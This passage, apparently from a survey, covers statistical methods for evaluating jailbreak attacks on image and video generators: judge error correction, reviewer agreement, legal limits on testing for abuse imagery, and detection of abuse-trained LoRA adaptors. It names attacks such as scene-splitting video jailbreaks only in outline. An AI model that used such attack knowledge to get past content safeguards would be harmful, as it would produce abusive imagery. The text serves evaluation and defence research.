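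A more specific policy can turn some apparent differences of opinion into questions of fact. Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026), in *Harm is not Universal*, worked with disability experts to list harmful ways of depicting people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. The lists contain features a reviewer can look for, such as an adult with dwarfism drawn as a fantasy character. On samples of 100 images, the experts' kappa was 0.97 for dwarfism and 0.65 for blindness and low vision. The experts then labelled 2,400 images that existing detectors had all passed as safe, and found that 37.5% of the dwarfism images and 32.2% of the blindness and low vision images broke the guidelines. These are not jailbreak rates, because the prompts were ordinary requests written by members of the two communities. After the samples, only one expert labelled each image, which is easier to defend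 for dwarfism because the experts had agreed more closely.

How to interpret disagreement between reviewers therefore depends on the category and on the research question. For nudity and gore, reviewers mostly agree, so a majority vote loses little information. For hate and stereotypes, a study of whether an image breaks a company's written policy can treat many disagreements as mistakes or as gaps in the policy. But a study of whether the image would harm people needs reviewers from the groups depicted, and should disclose when other reviewers outvote them.

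A study can also publish the votes. Quaye and colleagues give the counts for one, two and three raters, and their scoring system awarded an image 0.2 points for each rater who called it unsafe. Suppose three of five raters flag every image from one attack, and all five flag every image from another. Both attacks have an ASR of 100% by majority vote, but their average scores are 0.6 and 1. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2023), the organisers' earlier plan, proposed releasing every rater's label without fixing one definition of "safe", which would let readers apply their own rule.

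### Cost and harm to reviewers

Rastogi and colleagues paid each person $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average and covered about 50 images, which works out to 45 cents and 44 seconds per rating. At those rates, five ratings for each of 4,000 images, or 20,000 ratings in total, would cost $9,000 and take almost 250 hours. Longer forms take much more time. The professional raters in *Adversarial Nibbler* also had to classify the prompt, the attack and the people affected, and spent about five minutes on each entry. At that speed, 20,000 ratings would take nearly 1,700 hours.

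Researchers can save money by reviewing a sample, which also exposes people to fewer disturbing images. They have tried several other ways of limiting the harm:

- Rastogi and colleagues showed only the prompt at first, and raters chose whether to view the image or skip it. They also encouraged breaks and pointed raters to mental health resources.
- Jin and colleagues told annotators what the work involved, obtained their consent, and provided content warnings and mental health support.
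- Quaye and colleagues used professionals who had access to specialised support, because they thought it unethical to make competitors review one another's images.
- Qu and colleagues did all the labelling themselves so that nobody else had to see the images.
- Xu and colleagues had disability experts label the images so that members of the communities did not have to look at offensive pictures of themselves.

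Some of these measures affect the results. Authors who label their own data know what they hope to find. Experts may not see an image as the community would, although two disability organisations helped refine the guidelines Xu and colleagues used. If reviewers can skip images, they will probably skip the worst ones, and leaving those out would lower the measured success rate. A study should count skipped images separately and offer them to another reviewer who is willing to look.

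### Images that researchers may not generate

Researchers need outputs to judge before they can calculate an ASR, but producing sexual images of children is itself a crime. According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), even attempting to generate such an image is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, regardless of the person's intent or whether the attempt succeeds. Replacing human reviewers with a classifier would spare people from seeing the image, but researchers would still have to generate it.

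Researchers therefore have to keep such requests out of their tests and check public prompt sets for them before using those sets. Testing other sexual content also carries some risk. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images online, warned that testers could commit an offence if they accidentally created criminal images (IWF, 2025).

Suriyakumar and colleagues, some of whom work at the child-safety organisation Thorn, look for evidence inside the model instead. They study LoRA adaptors, small files that people add to an open image model to specialise it in a style or subject. Offenders train and exchange adaptors for abuse images, and the platforms that host adaptors need to find these without trying them out. The method, called Gaussian probing, works as follows:

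1. Add the adaptor to its base model.
2. Feed the model random noise, with no prompt written to elicit any content.
3. Run the usual denoising steps and record the activity of one or more internal layers at each step, without converting the result into a picture.
4. Average the recordings over all the steps, then over many samples of noise.
5. Give the average to a classifier that has learned from adaptors of known origin.

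If H(t, j) is the recorded activity at step t for noise sample j, with T steps and m samples, the adaptor's signature is:

Signature = (1/m) × Σⱼ [(1/T) × Σₜ H(t, j)]

An adaptor changes the model's weights, and when the changes are small, the model's internal activity shifts roughly in proportion. If adaptors trained on abuse images shift this activity in similar directions, a simple classifier can separate them from harmless ones. Averaging over many noise samples reduces the effect of any single sample.

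Suriyakumar and colleagues first tested Gaussian probing on legal material. For each experiment, they trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, and varied the training settings so that the classifier could not rely on them. They used three base models and tested on datasets the classifier had not seen. A simpler method that uses the adaptor's weights directly did better on some models, but they attribute its advantage to traces of particular datasets, which might not help with new datasets. They report that Gaussian probing also detected adaptors for child abuse images, which they accessed through authorised organisations.

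The method predicts whether someone trained an adaptor on prohibited images, but it does not measure an attack's success rate. It needs the model's weights, so an outsider cannot use it on a hosted service. It also does not cover harm that arises when users combine adaptors or merge models. False alarms are another serious problem, because users of one platform, Civitai, train hundreds of thousands of adaptors in a month. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 harmless adaptors, it would produce 1,000 false accusations, and nobody could lawfully check them by generating images.

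### The law on authorised testing

The United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess an AI image generator designed for child sexual abuse images, but allows authorised testing. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* describes a "technology testing defence", under which a minister can permit organisations to possess such generators for purposes such as testing what they can do. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, explains that the defence can also cover offences involving extreme pornography and intimate images shared or made without consent. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* gives AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as examples of testers that ministers could designate.

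The Act's defence depends on further regulations and protects only people whom the minister has authorised, so researchers have no general right to test. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026), the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026 and was due to take effect on 29 June. But *Crime and Policing Act what police forces need to know now*, a guide by the law firm DWF, says that only some provisions are in force and that others await regulations. Before starting, a tester needs to confirm that the testing regulations apply and that the authorisation covers the planned work.

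A tester in the United States has to start from the rule, described by Suriyakumar and colleagues, that the attempt is unlawful whatever its purpose. A British authorisation does not change that, so a company with staff or servers in both countries needs legal advice in each.

Other British laws affect tests that involve only adults. Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports that since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one. Prompting a service for a nude picture of a named celebrity could therefore be illegal even if the service refuses.

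Storing outputs can also create legal risk. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) explains that from 6 November 2026 it is an offence to possess pornographic images of certain acts, including strangulation, if a reasonable person would think that they show real people. The offence covers realistic AI-generated images, even if they were saved before that date. A legitimate reason for having an image is a defence, but the person who has it must prove that reason. Researchers who keep every output to rescore later should check whether their archive contains such images, and either delete them or record why they need them.

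## Correcting a success rate for judge errors and sampling error

Researchers who know how often an automatic judge errs can estimate the success rate people would have found by looking at every image. That estimate needs a margin of error, because any test covers only some of the prompts an attacker might send.

### What a judge's errors do to the rate

Let a be the true share of images that are harmful and m the share that the judge flags. The judge flags harmful images at its true positive rate (TPR) and harmless ones at its false positive rate (FPR), so on average:

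m = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

In the tests by Jin and colleagues, Q16 had a TPR of 40.95% and an FPR of 6.35%, and GPT-4o had 86.43% and 2.90%. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 images are harmful. Q16 flags about 20 of the 50, plus 60 of the 950 harmless images, for a measured rate of 8.1%. GPT-4o flags 43 harmful images and 28 harmless ones, for a rate of 7.1%. Other true rates give these results:

| True rate | Measured with Q16 | Measured with GPT-4o |
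|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| 5% | 8.1% | 7.1% |
| 50% | 23.7% | 44.7% |
| 100% | 41.0% | 86.4% |

Q16 overstates the success rate when harmful images are rare and understates it when they are common. If 5% of images are harmful, there are 19 harmless images for every harmful one, so even a low FPR produces more false positives than misses. At 50%, the two groups are the same size, and Q16 misses far more harmful images than it wrongly flags harmless ones.

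False positives and false negatives cancel when the true success rate a equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 9.7% for Q16 and 17.6% for GPT-4o. The measured success rate is too high when a is below that value and too low when a is above it.

### Working back to the true rate

Rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

a = (m − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. They call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

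For a measured success rate of 30%, the formula gives a true rate of 68% if the judge was Q16 and 32% if it was GPT-4o. Two papers could therefore report the same success rate even though one attack actually succeeds about twice as often as the other.

The formula can also give impossible answers. A measured rate below the FPR corrects to less than zero, and one above the TPR corrects to more than 100%. Yang and colleagues reported a 97% success rate for violent images, with Q16 as judge, which would correct to 262% using the error rates from Jin and colleagues. Those error rates therefore cannot apply to these images, although the 97% may still be right.

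Correcting for bias magnifies chance variation, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. A one-point change in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by 1.2 points with GPT-4o and 2.9 points with Q16. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as:

Variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/h₀ + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/h₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of images in the test, and h₀ and h₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful images that people labelled to measure the judge's error rates. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

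In a test of 400 images with a true success rate of 5%, the corrected rate has a margin of error of about 3.0 percentage points with GPT-4o as the judge and 7.9 with Q16. These margins are based on judge error rates measured on the 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful images that Jin and colleagues used. A researcher using Q16 could not rule out a true rate of zero, and would need about 3,700 images to match GPT-4o's margin.

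The margin with GPT-4o grows to 4.8 points if people have labelled only 100 harmless and 100 harmful images, and most of that margin comes from the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels between the two groups, which here works out to about six harmless images for every harmful one.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) explains why harmless images matter so much. If a is the true success rate, a small error in the FPR shifts the estimate in proportion to 1 − a, and one in the TPR shifts it in proportion to a. At a true rate of 5%, an FPR error therefore has 19 times the effect of an equal TPR error. If a researcher sets Q16's FPR one point too low, the corrected rate rises from 5% to 7.7%, but the same mistake in the TPR raises it only to 5.1%. For the same reason, correcting a success rate measured with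 Zhang and colleagues' detector requires its FPR as well as the 91.8% TPR they reported.

### False alarms in ASR-N

These formulas apply to single images. With ASR-4, a prompt that produces nothing harmful has four chances of a false alarm. If the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in N images is 1 − (1 − FPR)^N:

| Images per prompt | Q16 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
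| 1 | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| 4 | 23.1% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 48.1% | 25.5% |

With Q16 as the judge and four images per prompt, 23% of the prompts that produced nothing harmful would still count as successes. This casts some doubt on the 40.0% ASR-4 that Liu and colleagues measured for unaltered I2P prompts, because they also used Q16. If Q16 had the same error rate on their images, false alarms alone could have produced successes on up to 23% of the prompts that passed the prompt filter.

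Correcting an ASR-4 with error rates for single images can make the estimate less accurate. Suppose Q16 gives an ASR-4 of 30%. With single-image rates, the formula returns 68%, but the correction should use the rates for a whole prompt. The whole-prompt FPR is 23.1%, and the TPR ranges from 51.5% if one of the four images is harmful to 87.8% if all four are. With these rates, the true ASR-4 is between 11% and 24%, so the single-image correction raised the estimate when it should have lowered it.

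The errors are unlikely to be independent, because images from one prompt resemble each other and a judge may misclassify all of them in the same way. If it always misclassified them together, the FPR for a whole prompt would stay at 6.4%. Researchers can measure the actual per-prompt FPR by having people label all four images for a random sample of prompts. A human-verified ASR would exclude the judge's false alarms but would still omit the successes it missed.

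### Error rates borrowed from other images

A correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. Jin and colleagues used harmfulness scores to select 1,000 prompts from ordinary users, then measured GPT-4o's false positive rate on the resulting images. That rate may differ on the harmless images that failed attacks produce.

The attack results in the same paper suggest that GPT-4o's false positive rate is lower on attack outputs than on ordinary images. GPT-4o labelled 290 of the 2,985 outputs from PGJ and DACA harmful, and people confirmed 270 of them. If GPT-4o gave one verdict per prompt, it raised 20 false alarms on roughly 2,700 harmless images, a false positive rate of about 0.75%, compared with 2.9% on the ordinary images. Correcting the 290 with the published error rates gives about 244 harmful images, fewer than the 270 that people confirmed.

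One possible reason is that the image filter had already removed the harmless pictures that looked most like prohibited ones. The annotators may also have agreed with GPT-4o too readily. In a test without an image filter, the FPR could be higher than 2.9%. With GPT-4o as the judge, a measured success rate of 7% corrects to 7.3% if the FPR is 0.75%, 4.9% if it is 2.9%, and 1.2% if it is 6%.

Error rates can also differ between the systems or attacks in a comparison. In the two-system example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where the judge is 80% accurate on both, the following error rates account for the measured rates of 46% and 60%:

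| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |
| Corrected with the system's own error rates | 50% | 50% |
| Corrected with the average of both systems' error rates | 38% | 62% |

The 14-point gap is false because it arises only from the judge being more likely to flag system B's output. Correcting both systems with the same average error rates widens the gap to 23 points.

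*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking whether TPR − FPR is the same for both systems before using shared error rates, but warns that passing this check is not sufficient. In this example, the difference is 0.60 for both systems, so they would pass the check, but the shared correction would still fail. Comparing TPR and FPR separately between the systems would reveal the problem.

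Chouldechova and colleagues collect real cases of uneven errors from studies of text models. Judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for harmful output, for instance. In another case, the same jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge, which reversed the ranking. Image tests face the same risk, since the object classifier that Wei and colleagues tested was much less accurate on images from models that had undergone concept erasure.

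### Labelling a sample from every attack

The safest remedy is to draw a random sample of images from every attack on every system, have people label it, and use the labels to adjust the judge's verdicts on the rest. The simplest way of doing this is prediction-powered inference (PPI):

a = judge's rate on the unlabelled images + (people's rate − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

Suppose an attack produces 4,000 images and people label 400 of them, chosen at random. They call 60 harmful (15%), and the judge flags 50 of the same 400 (12.5%). The judge flags 12% of the other 3,600. The corrected estimate is 12% + (15% − 12.5%) = 14.5%. This method doesn't require calculating a TPR or FPR, and the sample contains the judge's mistakes in roughly the same proportions as the attack's full output.

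A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

a = people's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled images − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

If λ is 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's labels, and if λ is 1, it is the same as ordinary PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the best value for yes-or-no labels. It is the share of flagged images that people call harmful minus the same share for unflagged images, with the difference multiplied by the unlabelled share of the whole set. Suppose that in the example, people call 40 of the 50 flagged images harmful (80%) and 20 of the 350 unflagged ones (5.7%). Then λ is (0.80 − 0.057) × 0.9, or 0.67, and the estimate is 14.7%.

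The next table uses the variance formulas from Chen and colleagues and the error rates from Jin and colleagues. It gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, for a true rate of 20%, with 400 labelled and 3,600 unlabelled images:

| Method | Judge is Q16 | Judge is GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.3 | 3.0 |
| PPI | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| PPI++ | 3.6 | 2.4 |

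With Q16 as the judge, both Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI give less precise estimates than the 400 human labels alone. PPI++ gives slightly more precise estimates than those labels alone, an improvement equivalent to adding about 70 human labels. With GPT-4o as the judge, the improvement from PPI++ is equivalent to adding about 700.

Tests on real data support the ranking. Chen and colleagues used two language models to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, with human labels for a tenth of the cases. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide and contained the true rate about 90% of the time. Rogan–Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. Lee and colleagues, who favour Rogan–Gladen, tried seven judges on similar data, and the method was not more precise than human labels alone with any of them.

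Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike PPI, it can still work when the share of harmful images differs between the labelled set and the test set. In the labelled set that Jin and colleagues used, 47.5% of images were harmful, and GPT-4o's estimate was 4.9 points too low. If a study reused this set for an attack with a true rate of 5%, which GPT-4o measured as 7.1%, PPI would add the 4.9 points and give 12.0%. Rogan–Gladen would give 5%, provided that the TPR and FPR still held. The choice therefore depends mostly on where the labels come from. If people label a random sample of the attack's own images, PPI++ is the better method. If a study has only labels from elsewhere, Rogan–Gladen is more defensible, although the error rates it uses may not transfer.

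Fiedler tested what happens when two systems share one set of error rates. Two language models answered biology questions, and two other models judged the answers. The first model was truly more accurate than the second by 4.8 points. These are the estimated differences, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Method | Judge is Mistral Large | Judge is Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
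| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Without correction, both judges favoured the wrong model, and correcting with shared error rates made the mistake two or three times as large. The intervals excluded zero, so the wrong result would have looked statistically significant. Using separate error rates removed this false confidence but left intervals too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ favoured the right model, and it overstated the difference. The judges were very poor on the first model's answers, with a TPR only 9 to 18 percentage points above the FPR. PPI++ gives little weight to judges that weak, so its estimates probably reflected chance features of the labelled sample.

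Shen and colleagues propose a further method for when people can label only a few images, which estimates the success rate, TPR and FPR together and restricts the two error rates to ranges that are plausible given the labelled sample. They tested it on unsafe answers from a text model, where its mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true rate) was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. Estimating separate error rates for cases in which the judge was more or less confident cut the mean squared error by over 30% when labels were scarce. An image study could similarly estimate separate error rates for each category of harm. The ranges introduce a small bias, though, which matters more as the sample grows and chance variation shrinks.

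All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If reviewers miss a kind of harm, the corrected rate will leave it out too.

### Twenty-eight successes against twenty-three

A measured success rate has sampling error even if the judge is perfect. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Jin and colleagues recorded 28 successes in 400 prompts for SneakyPrompt (7.00%) and 23 for PGJ (5.75%). A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that contains the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. One common method, which Lee and colleagues build into their own interval, adds about two successes and two failures before calculating the margin of error. This method gives intervals of 4.9% to 10.0% for SneakyPrompt and 3.8% to 8.5% for PGJ.

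Two attacks can have overlapping intervals and still differ in success rate, so an interval for the difference is a better comparison. If the attacks had used separate sets of 400 prompts, the difference of 1.25 points would have an interval from −2.1 to +4.6, so either attack could be better.

The attacks started from the same 400 original prompts, however, so a researcher can compare them prompt by prompt. Prompts on which both attacks succeed, or both fail, are no help in deciding which is better. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results of this kind, uses only the prompts on which one attack succeeded and the other failed. Jin and colleagues publish only totals, which are consistent with several patterns. The p-value below is the probability of a split at least this uneven if neither attack were better:

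| Prompts where both succeeded | Only SneakyPrompt | Only PGJ | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 23 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 13 | 8 | 0.38 |
| 23 | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |

Even with the greatest possible overlap, the p-value stays above 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. The published totals are therefore enough to show that the difference on this generator is not statistically significant, but calculating the exact p-value would require the result for each prompt.

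Detecting a true difference of this size with 80% probability would take about 6,000 prompts per attack if each attack were tested on a separate set. If both attacks were tested on the same prompts, with the overlap in the middle row, about 2,600 would be enough. Pairing helps most when the attacks tend to succeed on the same prompts.

### Several results from one prompt

Across the seven generators, SneakyPrompt succeeded 216 times and PGJ 111 times, in 2,800 attempts each. Those attempts used only 400 original prompts, so treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. In the worst case, every prompt would have the same result on all seven generators, and the 2,800 attempts would carry no more information than 400. Assuming that success with one attack did not make success with the other less likely, the difference of 3.75 percentage points would then have an interval from about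 0.5 to 7.0. The evidence that SneakyPrompt had the higher ASR in this test is therefore much stronger across the seven generators than on Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone.

Several images from one prompt raise the same problem. If r is the correlation between the results of two images from the same prompt, then the images are worth roughly this many independent ones:

Effective number = total images / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

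Suppose that 130 of 200 prompts each work 34% of the time and the other 70 never work, a mixture that fits the results of TCBS-Attack. The correlation between images from the same prompt is then about 0.15, and four images per prompt, or 800 in total, give the same precision as about 550 independent images. A hundred images per prompt would be equivalent to about 1,240 independent images, and the limit is about 1,300 however many are added. Once a study has several images per prompt, adding new prompts usually improves precision more than adding images. For ASR-N, each prompt gives a single result, so the sample size is the number of prompts however large N is.

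The cluster bootstrap handles all of these complications together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments in reviews of scientific papers were similar, gives a procedure that transfers easily to images:

1. Draw original prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the real test. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
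2. For each prompt drawn, take all its images and the judge's verdicts on them.
3. Draw new values of the TPR and FPR that reflect how many human labels they came from.
4. Calculate the corrected success rate.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

To compare two attacks, researchers should keep both attacks' results for a prompt together in each draw, as Fiedler also advises, and record the difference between the corrected rates. A study that uses PPI++ can redraw the labelled and unlabelled images instead of the TPR and FPR, keeping each prompt's images together.

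The bootstrap fails when a test records no successes, because every redrawn sample also contains none and the interval runs from zero to zero. In 400 prompts, human reviewers confirmed no successes for Ring-A-Bell on Stable Diffusion 1.5. An attack with a true success rate of 0.75% would have about a 5% chance of that result, so the data rule out rates much above 0.75% but do not show that the attack never works.

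## Scoring generated video

A video is a series of still pictures, so researchers can score it partly with the methods they use for images. But a clip can be harmful even if every frame looks harmless, the harm may last only a moment, and many generators now add sound. Clips also cost more to generate than images, so most studies have fewer per prompt.

### Harm that no single frame shows

Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *T2VSafetyBench*, a safety benchmark for text-to-video models, call harm that emerges over time "temporal risk". They divide it into three categories:

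- **Sequential action:** the frames look harmless, but the action they make up is not.
- **Dynamic variation:** something changes into something else, such as a man who turns into a pig while eating a burger.
- **Coherent contextual risk:** harmless elements become harmful in combination, such as a billboard that shows the two halves of a swear word one after the other.

Attackers can aim for this kind of harm. *Jailbreaking on Text-to-Video Models via Scene Splitting Strategy* (2025) describes an attack that relies on the order of individually harmless events. *TEAR* (2025) argues that adversarial testing methods designed for text or still images are inadequate for finding temporal risks.

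### Four ways to score a clip

The simplest method treats the clip as separate pictures. The researcher extracts frames at regular intervals, has an image classifier or a vision-language model score each one, and takes either the maximum or the average. Suppose one frame in 20 scores 0.95 and the others score 0.05. The maximum is 0.95, so the clip counts as harmful at a cut-off of 0.5, but the average is only 0.095. The maximum is better for detecting whether a clip contains any harm, while the average reflects how much of the clip is harmful. Neither can detect harm that appears only across a sequence of frames, because the model scores each frame on its own.

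Alternatively, the researcher can show a vision-language model several frames together, in order, and ask about the whole clip. If one frame shows a raised fist and the next shows a man on the floor, the model can infer that someone hit him, but this is still a guess because the model wasn't shown what happened between the frames.

A third option is to give the whole clip to a video model, but many video models also process only some of the frames. Most of the models listed in *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2025) take either 8 to 32 frames per video or one frame per second. Many then compress each frame, which can remove small details.

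Human reviewers can watch the full clip with sound. This is slow, and they may miss something very brief, so they should be able to pause and replay the clip.

Researchers can also combine methods. *SafeLens* (2026), a video moderation system, saves time by screening videos with a lightweight classifier and frame captions. A study that did the same would still need to check a random sample of the clips that passed, because a quick check of individual frames could miss all the harm that appears only across a sequence of frames.

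### A half-second passage in a ten-second clip

Suppose a ten-second clip contains half a second of harmful footage, which could be anywhere in the clip. With five frames at regular intervals, the frames are two seconds apart, and the chance that one of them shows the harmful passage is 0.5 / 2, or 25%. Ignoring small effects at the start and end of the clip, the general formula is:

Chance of sampling the passage = length of the passage / gap between frames

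The chance reaches 100% when the gap is no longer than the passage. The next table assumes that GPT-4o judges each frame separately, with the true positive rate of 86.4% and false positive rate of 2.9% that Jin and colleagues measured on images. A clip counts as harmful if GPT-4o flags any frame.

| Frames | Gap | Chance of sampling the passage | Chance of sampling and recognising it | Harmless clips flagged |
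|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 seconds | 25% | 21.6% | 13.7% |
| 10 | 1 second | 50% | 43.2% | 25.5% |
| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 100% | 86.4% | 44.5% |

If 20% of a study's clips contained such a passage, the measured success rate would be about 17% with five frames, 32% with ten and 54% with 20. The five-frame result is closest to the true rate only because its errors nearly cancel out. It misses about two-thirds of the harmful clips, and most of the clips it flags are harmless.

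The figures in the last column are correct only if the judge's errors are independent. Frames from one clip look even more alike than images from one prompt, so the true figures are probably lower.

Requiring two flagged frames would reduce false alarms, but it would usually miss the half-second passage, because only one frame would normally fall within it even if 20 were sampled. It is better to sample many frames and have a person or a second judge review the flagged ones, along with the footage just before and after them.

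### How T2VSafetyBench checked its judge

T2VSafetyBench contains 5,151 prompts in 14 categories. Besides the three temporal categories, they include pornography, violence, gore, public figures, copyright and misinformation. (The abstract of the July 2024 preprint of *T2VSafetyBench* (2024) gives 12 categories, and some later papers repeat that number.)

Miao and colleagues tested nine generators on 689 of the prompts, with one video per prompt. They gave GPT-4o one frame per second of video, a definition of the harm and the original prompt, and told it to judge the frames rather than the prompt. They counted a video as unsafe if it scored above 50%. Sixty volunteers also watched the full videos, and at least three people assessed each one.

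The percentages below are averages of the published rates for the nine generators:

| Category | Unsafe according to GPT-4o | Unsafe according to people | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures | 62.1% | 60.2% | 0.896 |
| Gore | 33.5% | 43.9% | 0.806 |
| Sequential action | 42.0% | 44.0% | 0.752 |
| Copyright | 55.0% | 43.4% | 0.717 |
| Dynamic variation | 44.1% | 47.3% | 0.702 |
| Coherent contextual risk | 40.8% | 27.3% | 0.627 |

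Miao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a reasonable judge for large tests. Its average for each generator supports this, falling within about five points of the human average. But GPT-4o was less accurate in individual categories. On all nine generators, it flagged less gore and more coherent contextual risk than people did. For Kling, it flagged 85.7% of the copyright videos, while people flagged 38.1%.

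Miao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is poor at recognizing harm that emerges from linked elements. That weakness alone would make it flag fewer videos than people did, but it flagged more. GPT-4o also received the prompt, which may have led it to read a harmful meaning into videos that did not convey one. Scoring the same frames without the prompt would test this.

They also argue that one frame per second is enough, because the generators they tested changed the picture only gradually and because GPT-4o's judgments correlated with people's. Newer generators that can show faster action may not change the picture so gradually. The correlation is weak evidence that one frame per second catches harmful content that appears only briefly, unless many of the test videos contained such content.

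The generators' limitations also affect the rates. Pika, Ying and Vidu had higher rates of temporal harm than the other commercial models, which Miao and colleagues attribute to their greater ability to generate continuous action and change. Low rates from 2024 therefore do not reliably predict how often a more capable model would produce this kind of harm.

### Judges in later studies

Later studies often reuse prompts from T2VSafetyBench but score the results differently. *Two Frames Matter* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called TFM on four commercial video generators. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) studied harm that depends on sequence or linked meaning. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested models that generate video and sound together.

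| Study | Judge | What the judge assesses | What counts as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | GPT-4o | One frame per second, with the prompt | A score above 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | One frame every half second | Any unsafe frame |
| *The Temporal Moderation Gap* | A vision-language model | Eight frames in order | A score above 50% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Three experts | The generated video and sound | A majority finds the harm that the attack was aiming for |

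Chen and colleagues' method takes about ten frames from each five-second clip, compared with five under the older method. They count a clip as unsafe if any single frame is unsafe, so a clip that is harmful only as a sequence should never count. Yet TFM's success rates for sequential action range from 54% to 70%. These rates do not measure purely sequential harm, because the clips counted as unsafe must have contained a frame that looked unsafe by itself, or GPT-4o must have flagged a harmless one.

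False alarms were probably less common than the independent-error calculation suggests. When Chen and colleagues sent unaltered copyright prompts to the four services, only 4 of 200 attempts counted as successes. If most of those attempts produced a video, GPT-4o must have wrongly flagged far fewer than 25% of the clips. However, the researchers acknowledge that their method may miss brief harm between frames and be too strict on borderline cases.

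*The Temporal Moderation Gap* uses two kinds of judge. One evaluates the action across eight frames in order, and the other evaluates one frame at a time. Clips that only the first judge flags are the most likely to contain harm that is visible only across frames.

The sequence judge may still miss some kinds of harm. It flagged none of the 284 clips made from plain prompts for harmful linked meanings, while volunteers in T2VSafetyBench rated an average of 27.3% of videos in that category harmful. The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different tests, but having people watch a sample of the 284 clips would show whether the generator failed to convey the meaning or the judge failed to recognise it.

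Other studies use different models as judges. *Between Safe Boundaries* (2026) uses GPT-5. *RunawayEvil* (2025), which attacks image-to-video models, reports separate success rates for judges from the Qwen, LLaVA and Gemma families, so readers can see how much a result depends on the judge. *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) uses GPT-4o and cites earlier research in which GPT-4o's scores correlated highly with human ratings. As with images, that agreement may not hold for different videos or categories of harm.

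JailbreakDiffBench, the image benchmark by Jin and colleagues, reports experiments on image models and lists text-to-video models as future work in its supplement. It therefore doesn't yet provide evidence about video, although its abstract describes it as supporting both image and video generators and a comparison table by Jiang and colleagues lists it under both.

### Checks against people

*T2V-OptJail* (2025) reports success rates for three sets of attack prompts on the generator Open-Sora, as judged by GPT-4 and by people. GPT-4 judged that the paper's own attack succeeded 67.1% of the time, T2VSafetyBench 55.7% and DACA 22.3%. The human judgments gave 68.7%, 58.7% and 24.0%. GPT-4's rates were slightly lower than the human rates for all three sets, but the ranking was the same.

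*SafeCA* (2026), which proposes a defence for video generators, appears to support its ranking of defences in a similar way:

| Defence | Automatic ASR | Human ASR | Human / automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCA | 23.93% | 21.06% | 0.88 |
| T2VShield | 29.73% | 26.16% | 0.88 |
| SAFREE | 39.64% | 34.88% | 0.88 |
| VideoEraser | 43.25% | 38.06% | 0.88 |
| Keyword detection | 45.36% | 39.92% | 0.88 |

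The human rate is 88% of the automatic rate in every row and in three more results on another dataset. Separate human reviews would be very unlikely to produce such a constant ratio. Possibly, people confirmed 88% of a sample and the researchers applied that figure throughout. If so, the human rates would support the overall level of success but add no independent evidence for the ranking.

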